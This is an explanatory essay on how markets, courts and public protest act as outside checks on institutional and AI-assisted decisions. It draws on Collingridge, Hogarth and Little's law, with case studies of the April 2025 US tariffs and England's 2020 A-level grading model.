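# Markets, courts and public reaction as checks on AI-assisted institutional decisions

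## What an outside error signal is

An outside error signal is evidence that a decision was wrong, from people or bodies that the decision-maker does not control. It can be a bond sell-off after a budget, a court ruling that strikes down a rule, or a protest by parents outside a ministry. Governments, courts and companies depend on such signals to find some of the mistakes they miss themselves. Many of these institutions now make AI-assisted decisions, in which an AI system supplies the analysis, draft, classification or choice, with or without human review.

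The time between an error signal and a correction can range from days to years. In August 2020, after the pandemic had stopped school exams in England, a statistical formula set pupils' A-level grades, on which university places depend. It lowered about 39 per cent of the grades that teachers had proposed, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. The grades came out on 13 August and revised ones reached schools six days later, according to the official guidance *Taking exams during the coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (2020). Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used averaged income figures to claim money back from welfare recipients, began as a pilot in April 2015, and the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019. Both systems used simple automation, not modern AI.

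Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. So almost three of the four and a half years passed after many people had noticed that something was wrong.

### From mistake to correction

Several things have to happen before an institution corrects a mistake. The decision does some harm. Someone notices the harm. Someone traces it back to the decision that caused it. Then the institution changes course. Delay is the whole time from decision to correction, and it has three parts:

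delay = detection + attribution + correction

Detection includes the time the harm takes to develop. Attribution lasts until someone connects the harm with a particular decision. Correction is the time the institution then takes to act. When a pupil opens her results and finds a grade two below her teacher's estimate, detection and attribution take about a minute, and nearly all of the delay is in correction. With a slow-acting pollutant, most of the delay is usually in detection and attribution.

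The distinction between detecting a problem and acting on it matters because the remedies differ. Better monitoring shortens the time it takes to detect a problem, but it doesn't help when an institution already knows about the problem and carries on.

### How each part can fail alone

Whether a mistake gets corrected depends on speed, readability, independence, force and reversibility. Any one of these can be missing even when the other four are present.

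An outside error signal can be clear but late. A pension fund's forecast for 2050 will get an exact and undeniable test that year. If the forecast is wrong, everyone will know which number was wrong and the fund can still raise its contributions, but it will have collected the wrong amount for decades.

A readable signal shows which decision was wrong and roughly why. Suppose a hospital changes its triage software, staff rota and opening hours in the same month, and complaints double in the next. The complaints are a fast, strong signal from patients, and the board may be willing to reverse any of the three changes, but it doesn't know which one to reverse.

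Independence is the degree to which those who check a decision make different mistakes from those who took it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes a case from the 1930s known as the "Kehoe" problem. The findings of the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment came to set the threshold for safe exposure, and the threshold was wrong. When a few experts dominate a field in this way, a second opinion is likely to rest on the same work as the first, so a regulator could consult widely and hear the same error from everyone.

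Force is a signal's power to make the institution change course. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* recounts that in March 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears Australian welfare appeals ruled Robodebt's averaging unlawful. The ruling gave reasons, which made it about as readable as a signal can be, but the scheme ran for more than two and a half years afterward.

Reversibility is a property of the decision, not of the error signal. A decision is reversible if the institution can undo its effects without excessive expense or disruption once someone finds the error. The car is the standard example of a choice that became hard to reverse. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee what it would do to the air. Its harms are now well known, but changing it is difficult because whole cities depend on it.

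A visible fault is a defect that is easy to check, such as a false citation or a slip in arithmetic. A substantive error is a wrong conclusion or a bad choice, whether or not a visible fault accompanies it. A report can recommend the wrong policy with flawless footnotes, or the right policy while citing a paper that does not exist. Visible faults attract attention because anyone can confirm them in a few minutes, so a count of the errors that outsiders have caught will tend to overstate the share that are visible faults.

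### Collingridge on decisions that are easy to correct

The car example comes from David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy who described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but do not know what to change. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. Much of the expense comes from entrenchment, in which other technologies grow up around the first and have to be changed along with it.

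Collingridge thought better prediction could not solve the problem, so he advised making decisions that are easy to correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition. If such a decision is mistaken, people can discover the mistake "quickly and cheaply", the mistake imposes only small costs, and they can remove those costs quickly and at little expense. Besides delay and reversibility, the definition covers the expense of looking for errors and the damage an error does before it is corrected. A decision that is simple to reverse can therefore still fail his test if it does great harm in the meantime.

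He also wrote about which decisions fail it. Genus and Stirling summarise his warning signs as long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. Where nobody can say in advance what a remedy would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if the choice turns out badly.

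Croy's main objection is that this advice costs money and that, on Collingridge's own premises, nobody can know how much is worth spending. Collingridge accepted that someone has to pay for monitoring and for keeping alternatives open. But if nobody in 1908 could predict air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it or the damage it would do. A developer who wants to take the most correctable path can't tell which path that is, or whether the errors it guards against will be trivial. Croy suggests a modest revision in which he assumes that some prediction is usually possible and proposes that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct.

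The objection is strong for wholly new technologies, Collingridge's original target, but much weaker for an office that decides thousands of similar cases a year. Such an office can sample its past decisions, estimate how many were wrong and what each error cost, and roughly estimate what checking would cost. AI-assisted decisions include both new and familiar cases. A benefits agency that automates a familiar calculation is in a very different position from a carmaker in 1908, but a government drafting its first rules for a new kind of system may be quite close to that position.

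### Whether anyone learns from the signal

Correcting one decision is worth more if the people responsible also make better decisions later, which depends on the feedback they normally get. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, calls a learning environment "kind" when people receive timely and accurate feedback on their judgements, and "wicked" when the feedback is missing or misleading. In a wicked environment, people can become confident in responses that are quite wrong.

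Robin Hogarth's best-known example is an early twentieth-century New York physician with a reputation for diagnosing typhoid very early. He felt patients' tongues and predicted that they would develop the disease. He was invariably correct, because he did not wash his hands and was infecting them himself. His feedback was prompter and clearer than most officials can expect, but it was not independent, because his own examination caused the outcome that confirmed his prediction.

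Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, turned the idea into a more exact framework. They compare the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they apply what they have learned. The environment is kind if the information in the two matches, give or take random noise, and wicked if the mismatch is systematic. Their running example is a personnel manager who hires on a test score. Several things can go wrong for her:

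- She hires only people who score above 10, so she never finds out how the others would have performed.
- The local university lowers its standards and the strongest candidates stop applying, without her realising it.
- The people she hires get excellent mentors, and she credits the test with results that the mentors produced.

More data may be no help with any of these, since a larger sample can simply repeat the mismatch.

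The manager who never sees the rejected candidates at work gets one-sided feedback, which reveals errors in only some of the cases decided. Public bodies often have the same problem. An agency that wrongly refuses a claim may hear about it on appeal, but not if the claimant accepts the refusal and gives up. An agency that wrongly pays a claim will probably not hear about it, because the claimant has no reason to complain. Hogarth and colleagues concede that even a decision-maker who knows that observations are missing has no clear method for correcting for them.

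A related question is when to trust experienced people who have no outside check available. Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of intuition in experiments, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was remarkably good. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), their joint paper, gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn them through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

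Fire commanders tend to meet both conditions, because burning buildings usually give some warning before they collapse and the commander soon sees whether the guess was right. Long-range political forecasters don't meet the first, and the experts in Philip Tetlock's long study of such forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The same person can also be skilled at one task and poor at a closely related one. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but be much worse at judging signs of fraud. Professionals often learn from short-term tasks, but the feedback on their long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". People's confidence in an intuition doesn't show whether it is good, because they feel about as certain of bad ones.

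Kahneman and Klein were writing about individuals. Institutions have an extra difficulty because the person who decides, the person who receives the complaint and the person who could change the rule may never meet. Even if feedback is excellent by the article's standards, the decision-maker learns nothing from it when it stops at the complaints desk.

Building a predictive formula also depends on knowing how past cases turned out. In a review of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite, mechanical predictions beat clinicians' judgements in 63 and lost in only 8, largely because formulas apply weak cues consistently. But Kahneman and Klein list demanding requirements for building such a formula, including a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases and little chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. Where outcomes are late or one-sided, a formula fitted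 to them starts with the same gaps as a human expert. Human supervision may also help less than expected, because people grow less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

### The stock of uncorrected errors

Error rates are the usual way to compare a new decision process with an old one. They leave out how long each error lasts. The stock of uncorrected errors, the number of wrong decisions in force at a given time, takes both into account:

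stock = wrong decisions per month × average months to correction

This is an application of Little's law, a theorem about queues. The law is L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ is the rate at which they arrive and W is the average time each one stays. Here the items are wrong decisions, which arrive when the institution makes them and leave when it corrects them.

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains why Little's law holds using a single quantity, A, which here is the total number of months that wrong decisions spend in force over a period of length T. If there are N wrong decisions, the average stock is A/T, the average delay is A/N, and the arrival rate is N/T. Since A/T = (N/T) × (A/N), the average stock equals the arrival rate times the average delay.

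An imaginary office makes 100 decisions a month. Five per cent are wrong, and a correction takes six months on average, so 30 wrong decisions (5 × 6) are in force at any time. The office then brings in AI and makes 1,000 decisions a month, of which only 2 per cent are wrong. If the delay is still six months, 120 wrong decisions (20 × 6) are in force, four times as many as before, even though the error rate has fallen by more than half. To get back to 30 at the new volume, the office would have to cut the delay to a month and a half or the error rate to 0.5 per cent.

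| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per month | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share wrong | 5% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions per month | 5 | 20 |
| Months to correction | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong decisions in force | 30 | 120 |

These figures are for a steady state, in which the flow of errors and the average delay have been constant long enough that as many errors leave each month as enter. If every error lasts exactly six months, then 20 enter and 5 leave in each of the first six months after the office switches, so the stock is 45 after one month and reaches 120 only after six. An audit before then would make the new system look better than it is.

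Assuming the delay stays at six months is probably also optimistic, because the staff who used to correct 5 errors a month now face 20. Little describes a load test on a computer server in which response times rose gradually with the number of requests and then sharply, because the long queue itself slowed the server. An understaffed appeals office could plausibly slow down in the same way.

Little's law also holds for each class of item separately, which shows how an average delay can mislead. Suppose that 16 of the office's 20 monthly errors have a visible fault and are corrected in one month, while the other 4 have none and take 26 months. The average delay is still six months and the stock of uncorrected errors is still 120, but 104 of them have no visible fault. Anyone who watched only the corrections would see mostly errors with a visible fault.

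The number of errors does not measure the harm they do. The office also now makes 980 correct decisions a month, up from 95, which may well justify 90 more errors in force if each one is minor. Little also sets out a more general version of the law that allows a different weight for each item, so that a family without income counts for more than a misspelt name.

The long-run formula does not hold if some errors are never corrected, because it requires a finite average delay. If 2 of the office's 20 monthly errors are never corrected, they add 24 wrong decisions to the stock each year, so the stock keeps growing however quickly the office corrects the other 18.

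## The April 2025 US tariffs: markets within a week, courts within a year

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced tariffs of between 10 and 50 per cent on imports from almost every country. A week later he paused most of the increase, after share prices fell and the interest rate on US government debt jumped. The Supreme Court ruled the tariffs unlawful in February 2026. Investors therefore gave a fast outside error signal and judges gave a slow one, which led to different corrections. The only link to AI is that some people suspected officials had taken the tariff formula from a chatbot, but nobody has shown that they did.

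### Seven days in April

Trump announced the tariffs at 4 p.m. on a Wednesday. By Friday the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had lost about nine per cent, according to *President Trump’s Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Tully (2025) reports in *Why bond yields, not crashing stocks, were the ‘pain point’* that the fall in shares didn't seem to bother Trump much. He cared more about the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, the annual return investors get for lending to the US government for ten years, because it influences the cost of mortgages, car loans and company borrowing.

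At first the yield fell, as it usually does when frightened investors move their money into government bonds. Then investors began to sell the bonds as well. In a chart from the bank MUFG (2025), the yield falls from 4.17 per cent before the announcement to 3.99, then climbs to 4.51 on 9 April, the largest three-day rise since 2001. Published figures differ because the yield moves all day. Tully gives 3.86 per cent for 4 April, probably that day's low, and 4.34 for 9 April, after Trump had changed course. MUFG's 4.51 is from before he did, so it better measures the pressure on him. The rise from 3.99 is about half a percentage point using MUFG's figure for 9 April, and about a third using Tully's.

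The higher country rates took effect just after midnight on 9 April. At 1.18 p.m. the same day, Trump paused them for 90 days for every country except China. Bloomberg Law's *Bond Chaos, Deal Mania and Dimon* (2025) quotes him as saying "People were getting a little queasy" and reports that he had been watching the bond market that day. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the pause had been the strategy all along. The timing makes it hard to believe that was the whole story, but outsiders can't tell how much the bond market mattered compared with falling shares and worried executives.

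Bond investors can put pressure on governments because governments must keep borrowing. Foreigners hold about a third of all Treasuries, some $10 trillion, and they can lend elsewhere. Commentators call investors who sell a government's bonds in protest at its policies "bond vigilantes". Liz Truss's government in Britain faced such a sell-off after it announced about £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts on 23 September 2022. Yields on British government bonds rose sharply, and a new finance minister reversed almost all of the cuts on 17 October.

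The American signal was strong but hard to interpret. MUFG's list of causes includes fear of inflation, a weak Treasury auction, foreign selling, and the unwinding of leveraged trades and interest-rate swaps. Only some of these are judgements about tariffs. Trump could tell from the timing that his announcement had set off the selling, but he couldn't tell from the yield whether investors objected to the average tariff rate, the treatment of China, the method of calculation or the general unpredictability.

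### The formula

*Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, a short paper from the Office of the US Trade Representative, explains the method. For each country, officials looked for the tariff that would bring US trade in goods with that country into balance.

Let m be US imports from the country and x be US exports to it. Two more numbers describe how prices and buyers respond. The pass-through, φ, is the share of a tariff that shows up in import prices. The elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which imports fall when import prices rise by 1 per cent. A tariff of t then reduces imports by t × φ × ε × m. For trade to balance, this reduction has to equal the deficit, m − x, so

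t = (m − x) / (ε × φ × m)

USTR set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so they have no effect on the result, as Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) pointed out. The formula reduces to the deficit divided by imports.

Vietnam is an example. In 2024 the United States bought $136.6 billion of goods from Vietnam and sold it $13.1 billion, according to *Trump's Reciprocal Tariff Calculations Are Nonsense, Will Punish Mutually Beneficial Trade*, an article by Cole for the Tax Foundation, a think tank. The deficit was $123.5 billion, or 90 per cent of imports. The White House presented this 90 per cent as the tariff that Vietnam charged on American goods, including the effects of currency manipulation and trade barriers. It then halved the figure and rounded up, which gave 46 per cent. It also set a minimum rate of 10 per cent, which applied even to countries, such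 as Britain, that bought more from the United States than they sold to it.

Alan Cole mainly objects that nothing in the calculation measures a tariff or a trade barrier. Singapore is fairly open to trade and Brazil much less so, yet both got a 10 per cent tariff. He also sees no reason why trade between two particular countries should balance. Suppose a tropical country sells sugar to a forested one, which sells lumber to a farming one, which sells wheat to the tropical one. Trade between each pair is badly out of balance, but all three countries are better off, and forcing each pair to balance would destroy the trade. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, sees some economic logic in the formula, because tariffs raise prices and higher prices reduce imports, but considers it a rough calculation that treats bananas, oil and computers alike.

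### The chatbot allegation

Within a day or so of the announcement, users of the social network X were asking ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for an easy way to set tariffs that would even out trade deficits, and posting the answers. The chatbots proposed dividing the deficit by imports, or something close to it.

The match between the tariff formula and the chatbots' answers is weak evidence that officials used a chatbot. Dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest way to calculate a tariff from trade figures, so an official could easily have arrived at it without AI. The people who tested the chatbots also knew which answer they were looking for and may have worded their questions accordingly. Drafts, chat logs or testimony could settle the question, but none has become public. Investors reacted to the rates, and judges based their rulings on the statute, so both checks would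 have worked the same way whether or not officials used AI.

### An error that economists found in two days

In its 4 April post, AEI argued that USTR had used the wrong value for φ. USTR cited a study in which the economist Alberto Cavallo and colleagues found that earlier US tariffs on China passed almost fully into import prices but had a much less certain effect on shop prices. USTR's value of 0.25 is for shop prices. The formula needs the value for import prices, 0.945, because ε measures how imports respond to import prices.

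With that value, the product of ε and φ is 3.78 instead of 1, so every rate falls to about a quarter of its original level. Vietnam's falls from 46 per cent to 12.2 per cent. No country's rate exceeds 14 per cent, and most drop to the 10 per cent minimum. AEI considers the formula baseless and offers the correction only to show that the tariffs were far too high even on the government's own reasoning.

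The choice of ε is also open to argument, but the evidence points to a lower value, which would raise the tariffs. In its paper, USTR acknowledges that recent evidence puts the long-run value near 2 and describes its choice of 4 as conservative. With an ε of 2 and a φ of 0.945, Vietnam's rate would be about 24 per cent. So AEI has found a clear mistake, but its corrected table still depends on a disputed number. Yotov (2026), a more thorough attempt by economists at the World Bank and Drexel University, estimates separate elasticities for different products and trading partners. It finds that, for most countries, the tariffs needed to balance trade are significantly lower than the April rates.

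Detecting and attributing the problem therefore took two days, and anyone could confirm it by looking up the cited study. The government did not act on it. USTR lists the later presidential orders that changed the rates. Where their titles give a reason, it is retaliation, negotiation or a trade agreement, not an error in the calculation.

### The courts

Trump had imposed the tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that gives the president wide powers in a national emergency. He declared the trade deficit to be such an emergency. Importers sued, and the Court of International Trade, which hears customs cases, ruled against him on 28 May 2025, eight weeks after the announcement. The tariffs stayed in force during the appeals.

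The Supreme Court heard the case on 5 November and decided it on 20 February 2026. It held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose any tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The decision came 324 days after the tariffs were announced and 268 days after the first court had identified the error. The judges considered only whether the power to regulate imports includes the power to tax them, not whether the formula made sense or the tariffs were wise.

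Trump signed a replacement the same day, a 10 per cent tariff on imports from around the world under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows such tariffs for only 150 days. *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* (Wiseman, 2026) describes the plan to follow it with tariffs under Section 301 of the same act, which covers countries that the government finds to have engaged in unfair trade practices. On 23 July, a day before the 10 per cent tariffs expired, Trump imposed new double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries, according to *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (WTOP News, 2026). A trade court has ruled the Section 122 tariffs unlawful. *Trump's Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?* (James, 2026) reports that importers filed a class action on 2 December to preserve their claims to more than $31 billion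 paid under those tariffs.

The refunds have been slow. The government had collected about $166 billion under IEEPA from more than 330,000 importers. This total includes the separate tariffs that Trump had justified by citing drug trafficking, which the Supreme Court's ruling also covered. In March 2026 Judge Richard Eaton of the Court of International Trade ordered the customs agency to build a claims system open to every importer. The system opened on 20 April, and by 1 June the agency had accepted claims for $89.6 billion (Anderson 2026, *As US Customs refines its tariff refund system*). By August the government had paid back more than $115 billion, about 70 per cent of the total.

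Much of the remainder belongs to people who have trouble claiming it. *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes small businesses that lack lawyers or the right paperwork, others whose claims failed on technical errors, and individuals who had bought goods online. The government argues that only importers who sued are entitled to refunds, and it has asked an appeals court to overturn Eaton's order. On 8 October, the Court of International Trade certified a class action for those who have not sued. Lawyers for the class have asked for automatic payment to everyone, and the government has until 9 December to respond.

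Shoppers have no claim to tariff refunds. The money goes to the importer of record, the business legally responsible for the duty, which doesn't have to pass it on. James cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that about 26 per cent of the 2025 tariff increase reached consumer prices. The decision was mostly irreversible for customers who paid those higher prices, though large importers with good lawyers could get their duties refunded.

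### What the market corrected and what it left alone

| Problem | First outside finding | After | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and suddenness of the tariffs | Fall in share prices | 1 day | Partial, after 7 days |
| Wrong value for φ | Economists' criticism | 2 days | None |
| No legal basis | Court of International Trade | 56 days | After 324 days |

The correction on 9 April was partial because the 10 per cent minimum stayed and the rate on China rose to 125 per cent. Tully puts the average tariff after the pause at less than half of what Trump had been about to impose, but four times the level before he began. By the close on 11 April the yield was back at 4.48 per cent, almost its level before the pause, so investors were not satisfied with the tariffs that remained.

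Investors had little reason to care about the formula. The value of a bond or share depends on the rates importers will pay, and a 46 per cent rate affects that value in the same way whether officials derived it carefully or carelessly. The legal basis mattered to investors only because a court might later cancel the tariffs. Prices also carry little information about harms that are decades away.

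A fall in prices also doesn't prove that a policy is wrong by its own standards, since a government might think that more factory jobs are worth a lower share index. But the selling in April showed that the policy would soon be expensive, and that was enough to make Trump retreat from part of it.

### When traders expect a reversal

Once policymakers have given way to a market, traders may expect them to do so again. This weakens the next signal.

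Suppose a share index stands at 100 under good policy and at 80 under a bad policy that the government keeps. If traders think the government will reverse the bad policy with probability p, the index under that policy is the average of the two values, weighted by their chances:

100p + 80(1 − p) = 80 + 20p

If nobody expects a reversal, p is 0 and the index falls by 20. If traders are 90 per cent sure of one, the index falls by only 2, to 98. The policy is equally bad in both cases, but an index can easily move by 2 per cent in an ordinary week, so officials might not notice the smaller fall, or might take it as a sign that investors approve.

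A bigger problem is that p depends on what the government does, which depends on the index. Suppose the government reverses a policy only if the index drops below 90. If traders expect a reversal, the index stays near 100 and the government sees no need for one. If they expect the policy to stay, the index drops to 80 and the government reverses it, so traders are wrong either way. The index might hover around 90 while they guess, but then traders and the government learn little from each other.

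Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, worked out a general version of this problem. Their main examples are a board that may replace a chief executive and a supervisor who may step in at a weak bank. In their model:

- Traders know the company's true condition, and the share price equals its expected value, including any expected benefit from intervention.
- The board doesn't know the true condition. It sees the price and has its own estimate, which may be off by up to κ in either direction.
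- Intervention raises the company's value by T but costs the board something, so the board wants to act only when the company's condition is below some threshold.

Suppose a board intervenes when its company would otherwise be worth less than 50, and intervention adds 10. A company worth 45 if left alone will trade at 55, because traders expect the board to intervene. A company worth 55 if left alone will also trade at 55, because traders don't expect the board to do anything. So a board that sees a price of 55 can't tell from the price alone whether to act.

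The board's own estimate can settle the matter if its error is less than 5 in either direction, which is enough to tell 45 from 55. In general, κ must be less than T/2. When the board's information is very good, it always intervenes as it would have with full knowledge. When κ is below T/2 but close to it, other outcomes are also possible, in which a board watching the share price intervenes too often. With some kinds of debt, a supervisor watching the debt price intervenes too seldom instead. When κ is well above T/2, the model has no stable outcome. The paper interprets this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers stop quoting prices for companies in the doubtful range because they would lose money.

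Even though traders in the model have perfect information, the board still needs a good estimate of its own. Without one, it can't separate news about the company from guesses about how the board will behave. A government that closes its forecasting office because the bond market will warn it of mistakes therefore makes those warnings harder to interpret.

Some evidence for this effect comes from banking. Bond and colleagues cite 2001 research which found that the debt of weaker American banks rose in price after an unexpectedly poor rating from examiners, presumably because investors expected supervisors to respond. Other studies they cite found that the price of a bank's debt was only weakly linked to the bank's risk when government support was more likely.

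### Keeping the signal useful

Bond and colleagues consider several remedies. Watching two kinds of security, such as a bank's shares and its debt, rules out the mistaken outcomes when the supervisor's own information is fairly good, but doesn't help when that information is poor. Publishing the supervisor's estimate has the same effect and the same limit, and a bank that expects publication may give the supervisor less access. Promising to act whenever the price reaches some level doesn't produce the right decisions either, but it does prevent trade from breaking down.

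The most effective remedy in the model is a prediction market, in which traders buy and sell a contract that pays 1 if the intervention happens and nothing if it doesn't. The price of the contract gives p. With the index at 98 and the contract at 0.90, a government that knows the index would be 100 under good policy can work out what it would be if the bad policy stayed:

(98 − 0.90 × 100) / 0.10 = 80

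This requires an intervention that everyone can observe and verify, and a tariff reversal usually qualifies. But when p is high, a small error in the contract price causes a large error in the policy's estimated effect. The answer would be 75 if the contract traded at 0.92, and about 83 if it traded at 0.88.

Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, show that a government can sometimes do better by committing to rely less on market prices. In their model, each trader has only part of the relevant information and dislikes risk. The working-paper version, Bond and Goldstein (2011), explains the mechanism. When a government helps struggling firms on the basis of its own information, it removes some of the risk that traders face, so they bet more heavily on what they know and the price becomes more informative. When the government relies on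 the price instead, it removes less of that risk, so traders bet less and the price becomes less informative. The working paper also suggests that an overconfident policymaker, who trusts his own information more than he should, could improve the outcome.

The result holds for policies that help the weak, such as moderate bank rescues, and reverses for policies that make a bad situation worse for investors, such as closing a failing bank. Publishing the government's estimate helps in the earlier model but does harm in the later one, where it removes the advantage that made trading worthwhile. In the later model, publishing the government's goals helps instead.

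Bad news may reach prices more slowly than good news. *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage* (Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang) considers a trader who knows that a company is making a mistake. If he sells, the price falls, the managers notice and correct the mistake, and the shares he sold recover. He therefore earns less from his information and may not trade on it. Prices could also lose information if many traders relied on the same AI models.

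In all these models, decision-makers want to learn something from the price. Trump's case fits them imperfectly, because he knew what policy he had announced and may have retreated under pressure without changing his mind about it. But prices still fall less if traders expect a retreat, whatever the reason for it.

### Later tariff threats

In July 2025, as the pause ran out, Trump began sending foreign leaders letters with new rates. South Korea's rate was 25 per cent, the same as in April. The S&P 500 fell by 0.8 per cent that day. On Saturday 12 July he threatened the European Union and Mexico with 30 per cent tariffs, and the index rose slightly on Monday. By then traders expected him to back down and called this "TACO", for "Trump Always Chickens Out", a term a *Financial Times* columnist had coined in May.

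These muted reactions are what the theory predicts, but they don't confirm it. In the example above, the fall in the index equals the harm that the policy would do if it stayed, multiplied by the chance that it stays:

fall = harm × (1 − p)

A 0.8 per cent fall in the index is consistent with a harm of 10 per cent and a 92 per cent chance of reversal, or with a harm of 1 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of reversal. Nobody can tell which is right from the index alone, which is why Bond and colleagues insist on an independent estimate.

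The expected harm had probably shrunk. The rates that took effect in August 2025 were mostly well below those of April: 20 per cent for Vietnam instead of 46, and 15 for Japan instead of 24. Wiseman reports that revenue from import taxes peaked at $31.4 billion in October 2025, which at an annual rate is only a little over 1 per cent of US output. The economy also held up better than many investors had feared in April, helped by heavy spending on AI data centres. The July letters were also less of a surprise, because investors had known for three months that higher tariffs might return, so share prices already allowed for some of them.

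If traders had stayed calm only because they expected Trump to back down completely, shares should have dropped once he didn't. He signed the order setting the new rates on 31 July. The S&P 500 fell by 1.6 per cent the next day, but a weak jobs report came out that morning, so the cause is unclear. On 7 August, when the rates took effect, the index barely moved. This suggests that by August most investors thought tariffs at this level were tolerable. Expected reversals may still have played a role, since Trump had retreated part of the way and traders may have predicted roughly that.

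Large and unexpected threats could still move prices. On 10 October 2025 Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and the S&P 500 fell by 2.7 per cent. He softened his tone over the weekend, and on Monday the index regained more than half of the loss. In January 2026 he threatened several European countries with tariffs over their opposition to his plans for Greenland. The index fell by about 2 per cent on the first day of trading after the threat, and he withdrew it a day later. Both falls were far smaller than the one in April, and each retreat gave traders another reason to expect him to back down again.

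## England's 2020 exam grades: public reaction within days

In August 2020 a statistical model, not modern AI, set A-level grades in England. Pupils got their grades on 13 August, and the authorities abandoned the model completely after four days of protest. By comparison, investors took a week to push Trump into a partial retreat on tariffs. The grades that replaced the model's also had a serious fault.

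### How the model set a grade

The government cancelled the summer exams on 18 March 2020. On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed Ofqual, England's exams regulator, to arrange calculated grades instead and to keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. According to the education department's evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), ministers feared grade inflation because employers and universities might distrust the 2020 grades if they were known to be generous, and pupils from other years would look worse by comparison.

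Schools sent in the grade each pupil would probably have got in each subject, along with a ranking of their pupils in that subject. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting grades. For larger classes, which accounted for about four-fifths of A-level grades, the model did not use the teachers' grades. It used the school's past results to calculate how many of each grade the school should get, and exam boards gave out those grades in rank order.

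Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) works through an example with 35 pupils. For each grade, the share of pupils who get that grade or better is

P = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's pupils who achieved the grade over the previous three years. The other terms adjust for how able this year's group is. Ofqual predicted A-level results from GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, using the national relationship between the two. The term q is the prediction for this year's pupils, and p is the prediction for the earlier pupils. Some pupils have no GCSE record, so r shrinks the adjustment according to how many records are missing.

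Suppose a pupil at this school is ranked 18th and her teachers have put her down for a B. In the past, 42.7 per cent of the school's pupils got a B or better. The GCSE predictions are 43.7 per cent for this year's group and 38.3 for the earlier ones, and r is 0.89, so

42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5

That is 16.6 pupils out of 35, which rounds to 17. The top 17 get at least a B, and she gets a C. The calculation doesn't use the B her teachers gave her, and her own GCSE results count only as a small part of the group's.

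A later step could still have raised her grade. Exam boards turned each pupil's rank into a notional mark, with 100 marks to a grade, and then moved the national grade boundaries until the subject's grade totals matched their targets. She is about 8 marks short of a B, so a small shift in her favour would have given her one. The pupil ranked 35th fails without having sat an exam, because 4 of the school's previous 89 pupils failed.

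The model is unreliable when few pupils at a school take a subject. Ofqual therefore took the harmonic mean, a type of average, of the number of pupils in 2020 and the number in the school's past records. If this average was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. The model alone determined grades if the average was above 15, and exam boards blended the two in between. A class of 6 with 30 past pupils has a harmonic mean of 10, which gives the teachers' grades and the model equal weight.

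Teachers' grades were generous on average, so this exception helped small classes. In Latin, 72 per cent of schools had so few pupils that the model didn't apply, and the share of A and A* grades was 19.7 percentage points above Ofqual's statistical prediction. In maths the figures were 9 per cent of schools and 0.4 points. Ofqual had expected something like this. It could have kept the national totals down by grading larger classes more harshly, but decided that this would be unfair to their pupils.

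### Four days in August

According to Ofqual, 39.1 per cent of the 718,276 A-level grades that pupils received on 13 August were lower than their teachers had proposed. That is about 281,000 grades, of which some 25,000 were lower by two grades or more. Only 2.2 per cent of all grades were higher. Ofqual stresses in its summary that 96.4 per cent were within one grade of the teachers' proposals, but a pupil can lose a university place by missing a single grade.

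At first the authorities tried to keep the model by making appeals easier. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and then retracted them, as it explained to MPs in the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). A note on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) dates the decision to award teachers' grades to 17 August. Pupils kept their calculated grade if it was higher than their teachers' grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

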